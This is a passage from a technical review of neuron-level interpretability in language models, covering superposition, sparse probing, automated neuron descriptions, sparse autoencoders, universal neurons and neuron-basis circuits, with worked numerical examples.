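| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Random directions produced readable patterns as often as neurons did (second row), which is a more serious problem for interpreting neurons. A clear pattern in the sentences that most activate a layer-output neuron is therefore no evidence that the neuron is more meaningful than any other direction.

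Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours, so they have something in common even if the direction doesn't represent it. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, since a linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from. The sentences furthest along the same direction in another dataset are therefore likely to have something different in common.

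They tested the first part of this explanation by comparing the distances among the top sentences with the distances from each top sentence to its nearest neighbours. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions, the overlap averaged 0.026 for lists with a pattern and 0.010 for lists without one. The difference is statistically significant, but both overlaps are so low that closeness probably explains only part of the illusion. Some of the illusion also came from the annotators, one of whom recorded 0.56 patterns per list while another recorded 1.6.

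A few unusual sentences also filled much of the lists. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the others accounted for 48% of all top-ten places, and a question about a word in a Dr. Dre song was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when the researchers excluded such sentences.

Some directions did have a stable meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each dataset's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups. Within a single dataset, this held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It held in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, still far above chance. The words with the most such neurons were common ones such as "can", "is" and "are", which a person reading ten sentences about songs would hardly notice.

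### Three features in two neurons

*Toy Models of Superposition* proposes why a network might use one neuron for several things. Text has perhaps far more properties worth tracking than a network has neurons, but most of them are absent most of the time. Few words refer to Martin Luther King, for example. Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can use this sparsity to represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition.

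Their toy network compresses a list of features $x$ into a smaller number of neurons $h$ and then tries to recover the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. Suppose there are three features and two neurons, $b$ is zero, and the three directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0.87 & -0.87 \end{pmatrix}$$

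The first row gives the first neuron's activation for each of the three features alone: 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The neuron responds to all three, so it is polysemantic. The next table shows what the network recovers.

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Before ReLU | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | (−0.5, −0.5, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
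| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

A feature that is present alone comes back exactly, because ReLU sets the unwanted values of −0.5 to zero. If two features are present, each comes back at half strength, and if all three are present, they cancel out.

ReLU is essential here. Without it, each feature presented alone would leave two errors of −0.5. The squared error would be 0.5 per feature, or 1.5 over all three. Assigning two features their own neurons and leaving out the third would give a total squared error of only 1. This is why a purely linear network never benefits from superposition.

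With ReLU, the better arrangement depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the others. The triangle has an error of 0.5 when exactly two features are present, which happens with probability $3p^2(1-p)$, and an error of 3 when all three are present, which happens with probability $p^3$. Its expected error is therefore $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$. If two features have their own neurons instead, the best output for the third is the constant $p$, and the expected error is $p(1-p)$.

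| Probability of each feature | Error with the triangle | Error with two dedicated neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |
| 10% | 0.0165 | 0.09 |
| 33.3% | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 50% | 0.563 | 0.25 |

The triangle is better when each feature appears less than one third of the time and worse when it appears more often. At 1%, its error is about 65 times smaller, because the error from sharing neurons depends on features appearing together, which becomes rare much faster than the features themselves do.

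Trained toy networks behave similarly. Elhage and colleagues trained one type, with two neurons, on five features of unequal importance. When all the features were always present, the network represented only the two most important ones. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon. Larger layers have room for many more features, since the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

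The two neurons in this toy network have no nonlinearity, so rotating the triangle to any angle would not change the result. The network therefore resembles a transformer's layer output more than the inside of a feed-forward block, where neurons compute features as well as store them. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can compute absolute values in superposition, but Gurnee and colleagues note that researchers understand this kind of superposition less well.

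Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. They argue that polysemantic neurons are not proof of it, since features could lie at an angle to the neurons without outnumbering them. They also cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who showed that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

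### Probes limited to k neurons

Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition in real language models, using seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes for over 100 features, including parts of speech, programming languages and the occupations of people named in the text. They examined only feed-forward neurons, and measured their activations just after the nonlinearity.

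They limited each probe to at most $k$ neurons and varied $k$ from 1 to 256. If a probe on one neuron does as well as a probe on many, that neuron may be dedicated to the feature. For small $k$, they used an algorithm that finds the provably best set of neurons, which avoids the problem of a poor ranking. But to save time, they first kept only the neurons whose average activation differed most with and without the feature. Probeless ranks neurons by this same difference, so the algorithm finds the best set only among neurons that Probeless would rank highly.

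A high score at a larger $k$ is also ambiguous. If one neuron detects "living female footballer" badly and three detect it well, the three may represent that feature in superposition. Or the model may have no single feature for it and combine separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing football, in which case a probe would need all three neurons even without superposition.

### Word sequences in the early layers

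The clearest evidence for superposition came from 21 compound terms, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. For "social security", the probe had to distinguish texts ending in those two words from texts ending in "social" plus another word, or in another word plus "security". For every term, Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons in the early layers that each made this kind of distinction almost perfectly.

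On a much wider range of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. One neuron in the 70-million-parameter model responded to "prime factors", among many other sequences. When the researchers searched 10 billion tokens for the text that activated it most, 16 of the top 20 examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those examples would have concluded that the neuron detects German, so the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in layer outputs also affects feed-forward neurons.

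Several such neurons can together identify a sequence that none can identify alone. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 1 for "social security" and for a thousand other sequences, and no other sequence activates more than one of them. Their activations sum to 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for anything else. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that came close to this. Each was sometimes more active for other text than for "social security", but their summed activation separated the term almost perfectly from all the other word combinations the researchers observed.

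Word sequences are especially suitable for superposition because only one two-word sequence can end at any token. Two of these features are never present at once, so the problematic rows in the triangle example's table never occur.

The case for superposition also requires that features outnumber neurons and that the neuron axes matter. Gurnee and colleagues give a plausible argument that features outnumber neurons, though they don't count them. GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons, and they think it probably has information about more people than that, even before counting any other kind of feature. To test whether the axes matter, they multiplied the activations by random matrices and compared the 50 best neurons for each term with the 50 best random combinations. The neurons predicted the terms better, so the neuron axes are not arbitrary in these layers.

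They also found indirect evidence of superposition in the weights. An idealised network that detects word sequences in superposition needs large input weights and strongly negative biases, so that a neuron stays off unless its input matches closely. The product of input weight size and bias was unusually large in magnitude in roughly the first quarter of the layers. This fits the theory, but large weights in early layers could have other explanations.

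### Neurons for French, Go and patents

The middle layers contained neurons that seemed to respond to only one kind of text. One was active on French, one on US patents and one on code in the programming language Go. Many programming languages use the word "return", but the Go neuron responded to it only in Go code. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons help a model interpret words whose meaning depends on context.

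To check whether the models used these neurons, the researchers set one at a time to zero. In the 70-million-parameter model, which has 12,288 neurons, zeroing a French neuron raised the prediction error on French text by 8% on average. In the largest model, which has 524,288, zeroing one raised it by only 0.2%. The errors on other kinds of text hardly changed. These results are much cleaner than those of most earlier ablations.

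Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to prove that these neurons are monosemantic. The French neuron also responds to French names in English text, which might or might not count as a separate property. Many of the code neurons are inactive in comments, so "code" isn't quite the right label. A neuron might also respond to something so rare that no random sample of text would reveal it.

A high score can hide such responses. Another of their neurons, found by a probe for the titles of scientific papers, had an F1 above 0.95, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the others were on section titles. These barely affected the score because the probe's test data contained many tokens from paper titles and relatively few of any other particular kind.

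Consider a hypothetical neuron that activates on every title token and on one in a thousand other tokens. In a test with 1,000 tokens of each kind, 1,000 of its 1,001 activations are on titles. But if only one in a thousand tokens of ordinary text is a title token, a million tokens contain 1,000 title tokens and 999 others that activate the neuron, so titles account for only about half of the same neuron's activations.

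The neurons for athletes had similar problems. Probes for players of particular sports identified neurons that responded to everything about the sport, including the athletes' names. The exception was the neuron for ice hockey players, which seemed to respond to Canada.

On average, a feature needed fewer neurons in larger models. This was especially true of features such as programming languages and facts about people, while parts of speech and compound terms changed little. Some features may instead spread across more neurons as models grow. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a large model might replace one neuron for words in capital letters with separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and people shouting online.

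The researchers hoped to find a neuron for false statements, but a probe needed about 1,024 neurons to reach 90% accuracy. They attribute this result to a general pattern of surprise rather than a feature for falsehood. Individual neurons could predict a person's gender or occupation, but setting them to zero had very little effect on the model's answers to questions about these facts. Either the model had already computed the fact elsewhere, or other neurons carried the same information.

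### What happens to the earlier claims

Neurons that respond to several unrelated things cast the most doubt on labels based on top examples, such as those for Kádár and colleagues' electronics unit and Dalvi and colleagues' month neuron, because these labels describe only the extreme end of a neuron's activations on one corpus. Coloured text, as in Karpathy's work, is somewhat more reliable because it shows every activation in a passage, but a few passages from one novel can't show what a cell does in other kinds of text.

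Claims that a neuron responds only to its property are also in doubt. Most of the methods compare a neuron's activations on text that has the property with its activations on text, selected by the researchers, that lacks it. A neuron can pass such a test, as the expert units of Suau and colleagues did, and still respond to many other things that the comparison text doesn't contain. If it does, "the neuron for birds" is the wrong name, even though the measured precision is correct.

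Polysemantic neurons also make it harder to rule out side effects of ablation. Zeroing a neuron removes its contribution to everything it responds to, and researchers notice the damage only if they test for it. Average performance on general text can hide severe damage on a rare word sequence. The edited neurons' other functions could also explain why Dai and colleagues' edits harmed unrelated facts more than random edits did.

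Measured accuracies and effects still hold for the data used to measure them, even if the neurons also respond to other things. Examples are the sentiment neuron's accuracy on film reviews and the effect of zeroing the LSTM's plural unit. Lakretz and colleagues' account of the plural unit's gates is also stronger evidence than a list of examples. But they tested the unit on sentences chosen to study agreement, so it may have other roles in other text.

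### Does training make the layer-output axes special?

Much of the work on BERT, including that of Bolukbasi and colleagues, studied layer outputs rather than feed-forward neurons. In theory, the axes of a layer output should be arbitrary, which would explain why random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did.

In practice, the axes are not entirely arbitrary. Tim Dettmers had found that in large transformers a few coordinates of the layer output take values up to 20 times larger than any other. If the axes were arbitrary, such large values should be spread over many coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model whose layer outputs have 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of these coordinates sometimes took values beyond ±6, the paper's threshold for an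 outlier.

They also measured kurtosis, which needs no threshold. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and it is high when a few values are extreme. If the axes are arbitrary, the coordinates of a vector should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The trained model's vectors had a far higher kurtosis, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

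High kurtosis shows that some axes are special, but not that most of them are. If 1,280 coordinates are drawn from a standard normal distribution and one is then set to 20, the variance rises to about 1.31 and the average fourth power to about 128, so the kurtosis is roughly $128/1.31^2 \approx 74$. A single outlier can therefore produce high kurtosis while the other 1,279 coordinates remain arbitrary.

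Elhage and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the outliers. They replaced layer normalisation with a version that treats all directions alike, and the outliers remained. Rotating the trained model's weights hardly changed its predictions, so the model does not depend on its particular axes, even with the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

They then trained new models with a fixed random rotation between the layer output and the blocks that read from it and write to it. These models performed as well as the original, but the coordinates of the layer output had a kurtosis of about 3. The extreme values appeared instead in the rotated vectors that the blocks received. When every block had a different rotation, the extreme values almost disappeared. So the special axes seem to come from how training updates the weights inside the blocks, and the effect is strong only if all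 the blocks share the same axes.

This points to Adam, the training algorithm that de Varda and colleagues also suspect. Adam divides the update to each weight by the typical size of that weight's gradient, so its updates depend on the choice of axes. On the first step, a gradient of (1, 0) produces an update proportional to (1, 0). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (0.71, 0.71), and the update is proportional to (1, 1), which is 41% longer. Ordinary gradient descent would produce the same update in both cases.

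Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only tentatively, because they had not compared it with another algorithm. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, makes that comparison. It points out that rotating a network's parameters, training it with ordinary gradient descent and then reversing the rotation gives the same model as training without rotation, but doing this with Adam gives a different model.

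Training thus gives layer outputs some special axes, but this only weakly supports interpreting their neurons one by one. Even 60 outliers make up less than 5% of a layer's coordinates, and an extreme value doesn't make a coordinate meaningful. In De Varda and colleagues' matching test, which measures meaning more directly, the original axes had only a slight advantage.

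## Automatic descriptions of neurons, and the contest with learned features, from 2023

By 2023, it was no longer practical to study a whole model by reading each neuron's top contexts by hand. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 307,200 feed-forward neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write a short description of every one of these neurons, then scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activations.

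### Describing, simulating and scoring

The researchers ran GPT-2 XL over 50,000 texts and gave GPT-4 the ones that activated a neuron most, with the activation next to each token. GPT-4 produced a short description, such as "days of the week". A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, received only this description and another text, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a perfect description scores 1 and a useless one about 0.

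OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Most of the well-described neurons were "not very interesting". People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability* that scores were lower in deeper layers and much lower in larger models.

A low score can mean that GPT-4 missed the pattern, that the simulator applied a good description badly, or that the neuron has no short description. Bills and colleagues therefore looked for directions that are easier to describe than neurons. They started from a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction to better match the simulator's predictions, and repeated the process. These directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. GPT-4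 can therefore describe some directions well, which suggests that many neurons have no short description. But the procedure adjusts the directions to raise their scores, so the result doesn't show that GPT-2 XL uses them.

The descriptions also cover only what activates a neuron, not what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which might make a capital letter more likely or might help count sentences. Bills and colleagues did devise a score for effects. They replaced a neuron's activations with the simulated ones, measured how much the model's output changed, and computed

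$$1-\frac{\text{change in output with the simulated activations}}{\text{change in output with the neuron's average activation}}$$

If substituting the simulated activations changes the output a fifth as much as substituting a constant average does, the score is 0.8. Calculating this score takes a lot of computation, so they mostly used the correlation.

### Testing the best descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the descriptions of 300 neurons in two ways. They drew the neurons at random from about 1,700 that scored at least 0.8, roughly the top 0.6%. First, GPT-3.5 wrote sentences with words that fit each description. Second, the researchers searched a large corpus for words that activated each neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fit the description.

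On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the words that fit its description, and only 50% of the words that activated it fit the description. These figures give an F1 score of 0.56. The neuron for "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday" in the examples, and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

A description can get a high correlation and still be wrong, because the score for each neuron came from only ten texts, five with top activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000 and 2001". The mistake lowers the score only if "2001" appears in one of the ten texts. If one text in a thousand contains it, the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.5%.

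The test is harsh in that Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a response, whereas GPT-4 was given mainly the neuron's strongest activations. A description could be right about those and still fail on the weak ones. They also found almost no correlation (−0.1) between a description's original score and its F1, but all 300 original scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range would hide most relationships.

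The other test was whether the neurons affect the output as their descriptions suggest. A model given "The year after 2023 is" should continue with 2024. If a neuron encodes the year, giving it the activation it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues ran swaps of this kind on tasks involving numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, which cover 27% of all the descriptions. For each concept, they swapped the neurons with the best-scoring descriptions, starting with the top 1% of a layer and then increasing the share.

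On most tasks, these neurons had about as much effect as random ones, and only the number neurons did better. Neurons chosen for being active on the relevant words and inactive on the others had far more effect than either set, but this method used the test inputs themselves, which gave it an advantage. In the first layer, a fifth of the neurons, chosen this way, accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. That is still about 1,280 neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer. Redundancy could explain part of that result, as in earlier single-neuron tests, but not why a good description was no better than chance at picking out a group of neurons that matter.

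They also question whether ordinary language is suited to describing neurons. Over 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, no single phrase can describe it well. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits a neuron's behaviour into several meanings before describing it. One language-model agent reads the texts that activate the neuron most and lists every plausible cue. Another breaks the list into single conditions, and a third groups similar conditions into clusters. The last agent rewrites each cluster's description about five times, using the earlier versions and their scores.

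These are the results for one later layer of each model.

| Model and layer | Meanings per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 20 | 4.70 | 0.464 | 0.516 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 2.22 | 0.517 | 0.619 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 2.26 | 0.461 | 0.562 |

Rewriting helped in every layer tested. But both versions had already split the neuron, so this comparison measures the value of rewriting, not of splitting. The number of meanings may also be too high, because the first agent keeps every cue by design, or too low, because the agents receive only text that strongly activates the neuron.

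### From neurons to learned features

Researchers at Anthropic stopped using the neuron as the unit of description. In their view, superposition gives each property its own direction across many neurons, so the task is to recover those directions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 feed-forward neurons. One of them responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

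They had first tried to train models whose neurons would each respond to one thing, in the extreme case by letting only one neuron be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. A small example shows why. Suppose four properties, A to D, are equally common, never occur together, and each predicts a different next word. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If it is on only for A, the model predicts A's word perfectly but splits its probability evenly among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx 0.82$. If it is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. Training reduces loss, so it favors the polysemantic neuron.

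A later attempt sets most of a model's weights to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that the neurons involved in simple tasks often match natural concepts, but that sparser weights make the model less capable. A reply, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, argues that the method for isolating those neurons can misrepresent how the model works.

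Bricken and colleagues instead left the transformer as it was and trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on its activations. From the vector $x$ of neuron activations, the autoencoder computes feature activations $f_i$ and uses them to rebuild the vector:

$$f=\text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big),\qquad \hat{x}=b_d+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a learned direction of length 1, which they call a feature, $W_e$ is a matrix of weights, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are constant vectors. Training minimises

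$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second is an L1 penalty, which favours using few features.

The penalty matters because there are more features than neurons, so a vector can be rebuilt exactly in many ways. In the earlier example, the three directions in two neurons are 120 degrees apart and add up to zero. The vector (1, 0) therefore equals the first direction alone, but also twice the first plus the other two. The penalty is four times as large for the second option, so training pushes toward using the single feature.

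The penalty also causes some reconstruction error, even when the autoencoder has found the right direction. To rebuild (1, 0) from the first direction, the autoencoder minimises $(1-f)^2+\lambda f$, which is smallest at $f=1-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.2$, it returns (0.9, 0) instead of (1, 0).

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. They found features that had a specific function but matched no single neuron, and judged the typical feature interpretable and closer to monosemantic than the neurons. They left open whether the model is really made of such features or the features are just a convenient description. They also found no satisfactory single measure of whether an autoencoder had worked.

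The result held in a much larger model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) compared 100 random features of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random feed-forward neurons. The features were significantly more interpretable on average, and their activations were more specific to what they seemed to represent. Researchers soon applied automatic description to features as well, and it became cheaper. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

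### Features and neurons on factual recall

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, compared features with knowledge neurons, the neurons that supposedly store facts. They used two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, for which Google had already published sparse autoencoders. To measure a unit's influence on a fact, they set it to zero and computed the share of the correct answer's probability that was lost:

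$$\Delta\text{Prob}=\frac{P_{\text{before}}-P_{\text{after}}}{P_{\text{before}}}$$

They measured interpretability with a version of the OpenAI score in which GPT-4o mini predicts the activations. The next table gives approximate results for features of the layer output and for neurons.

| Measure | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Probability lost, all selected units | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Probability lost, top unit only | 0.6 | 0.2 |
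| Average interpretability score | 0.6 | 0.15 |

Part of the gap arises because the units come from different places in the model. A layer output contains the contributions of all the layers so far, while a feed-forward neuron contributes to only one layer, so removing something from the layer output should do more damage. Features of the feed-forward activations are a fairer comparison. Removing those lowered the answer's probability by about three-quarters, still much more than removing neurons did. Ablating a feature also replaces the model's real activation with a reconstruction, and errors in the reconstruction may add to the drop.

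Chen and colleagues also tested how specific the units are. They picked five relations, found the units for facts with those relations, and ran the model on sets of 2,591 facts in which the share of such facts rose from 0% to 100%. The features' average activation rose steadily with the share. The neurons were already clearly active at 0%, and their average activation changed little. This comparison depends less on where the units are, and it is the paper's most direct evidence that neurons found for particular facts also respond to unrelated ones.

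### Neurons that reappear in other models

Neurons have some advantages that these scores don't measure. A neuron is part of the model, whereas a feature belongs to a second network trained to imitate it, so studying neurons requires no extra training and introduces no reconstruction error. Barez and colleagues list several ways autoencoders fail. Some features never become active, some are duplicates, and some split into narrower ones or lose part of their function to another feature. Retraining an autoencoder from a different random start also gives partly different features.

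If neurons are meaningful units, one might expect separately trained models to develop the same ones. Bau and colleagues had used this idea to rank neurons in translation systems. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, applied it to five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting points, and added the baseline that was missing from the earlier work. They ran the models over 100 million tokens and computed for each feed-forward neuron $i$ of one model

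$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m}-\max_j \bar{\rho}_{ij}^{m}\Big)$$

where $m$ runs over the other four models, $\rho_{ij}^m$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar{\rho}_{ij}^m$ is the correlation after a random matrix has mixed the neurons of each layer. A neuron whose best matches average 0.8, or 0.25 after mixing, has an excess correlation of 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if the excess is above 0.5, though they say there is no principled threshold.

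Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium passed, or about 1.3%. The share was similar in a small Pythia model and higher, at 4.2%, in GPT-2 small. These neurons are usually easy to interpret. The most common kind responds to a particular word or part of a word. Others respond to position in the text, to the previous token, to plurals or negation, or to a topic such as places in Canada. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron responds to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it.

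Some universal neurons are easier to understand by their effect on the output. In the later layers, many raise or lower the probability of a set of related tokens, such as years. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium has large weights but hardly favours any word over another. It seems to control the model's confidence, so no probe for a property of language would have found it. Before the model computes its word scores, it divides the layer output by its standard deviation. A neuron that adds a large vector in a direction with little direct effect on the scores increases this standard deviation, so all the scores shrink. If two words have scores of 2 and 0, their probabilities are 88% and 12%, but with the scores halved they are 73% and 27%. Fixing the neuron at high values made the model less confident overall, although in some cases it made the model more confident.

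Gurnee and colleagues took the low percentages as further evidence that neurons are the wrong unit for most of what a network does. But the percentages don't measure how many neurons are interpretable, because a neuron can have a clear function in one model even if another model spreads that function over several neurons. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), reports that over 80% of universal neurons stay universal from one stage of training to later ones, and that ablating universal neurons significantly worsens the model's predictions.

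### Subject-verb agreement with about 200 neurons

The best argument for neurons so far comes from work on circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), most of them at the research lab Transluce, asked in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* how many units a model needs for a task, and whether it needs fewer features than neurons. They returned to subject-verb agreement, using Llama 3.1 8B and sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have".

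They ranked the units by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the top ones, and fixed all the others at their average activation. Let $m$ be the model's preference for the right verb form over the wrong one. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit only})-m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model})-m(\text{nothing})}$$

where "nothing" means that every unit is at its average. If the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 with nothing and 3.6 with the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9. They also removed the circuit and kept the rest, in which case the same fraction should be close to 0.

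About 200 feed-forward neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, averaged over four sentence types. The model has 458,752 such neurons. The count of 200 treats a neuron at two positions in the sentence as two units. Circuits of autoencoder features were about the same size. Arora and colleagues give two reasons why neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons. Those comparisons used the *output* of the feed-forward block, whose axes are not special, and switching to the neurons inside the block made circuits about 100 times smaller. Replacing integrated gradients, the method behind knowledge neurons, with a method called RelP closed the rest of the gap. RelP treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers, so one backward pass gives the scores.

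They then traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" From 257 high-scoring neurons, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Weakening the Texas group made the model name other state capitals. Changing five of the six groups changed the top answer. For most of 50 such questions, steering a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. Huang and colleagues had found no such neuron in GPT-2 XL.

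The neurons in a small circuit aren't necessarily monosemantic, since agreement sentences can't show what else those neurons respond to. Automatic descriptions are also still weak. Arora and colleagues read the top examples of one neuron in the agreement circuit and found that its negative activations mark plural subjects in English, but the automatic description for those activations begins "direct references to objects or concepts". Arora and colleagues also concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

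### Learned features that turn out to be neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski found that learned features and neurons partly overlap. They examined 13 published transcoders, which are relatives of the sparse autoencoder that read the input of a feed-forward block and predict its output through a few active features. Many of the transcoders' features were close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. They call these neuron features.

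Neuron features are a minority of each dictionary, but they are active much more often than the others. In the late layers of the smallest Gemma 3 model, they made up 5.9% of the features and 57.9% of all feature activations. In the late layers of the largest model, the figures were 37.1% and 82.8%. Neuron features were rare in early layers.

Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the model, partly because the others tend to change between training runs of the transcoder. Their counts make this less clear. The table below shows how many features of a Gemma 3 4B transcoder had a close match in a second training run.

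| Features in the dictionary | With a match in the second run | Share of those that are neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 67% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 48% |

Only about 2% of the features in the largest dictionary reappeared, which is a serious problem for the view that they are the model's real units. But over half of those that reappeared were not neuron features, so large transcoders find some stable structure that single neurons don't capture.

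They also compared transcoders directly with the neurons, keeping only the most active neurons for each token (about 50).

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Keeping the model's next-word predictions | Neurons do better, after some training |
| Rebuilding the block's output | Transcoders do better |
| 113 text classification tasks | Neurons do as well or better in all eight comparisons |
| Interpretability of the strongest activations | About equal |
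| Interpretability across the full range of activations | Transcoders do better |
| Finding a unit for a two-word phrase | Transcoders do better, 75.6% against almost 0% |

The first result needs a learned correction to the output of the remaining neurons. Those neurons did badly without it, so the advantage of not having to train anything is partly lost.

The last row is consistent with the earlier evidence that neurons represent word sequences in superposition. A classifier could detect the phrases from single neurons almost perfectly (0.988 out of 1), but the text that most strongly activated those neurons almost never contained the phrases.

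At present, neurons are a reasonable first choice in late layers and for tracing which parts of a model produce an answer, and any new kind of feature should have to outperform them there. Learned features are better for early layers, for rare and specific properties, and for weak activations, where neurons are still hard to interpret. Which works better may also depend on the architecture. In Gemma 4 26B, which has many more neurons and uses only some of them for each token, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a matching neuron for 20.1% of the two-word phrases.
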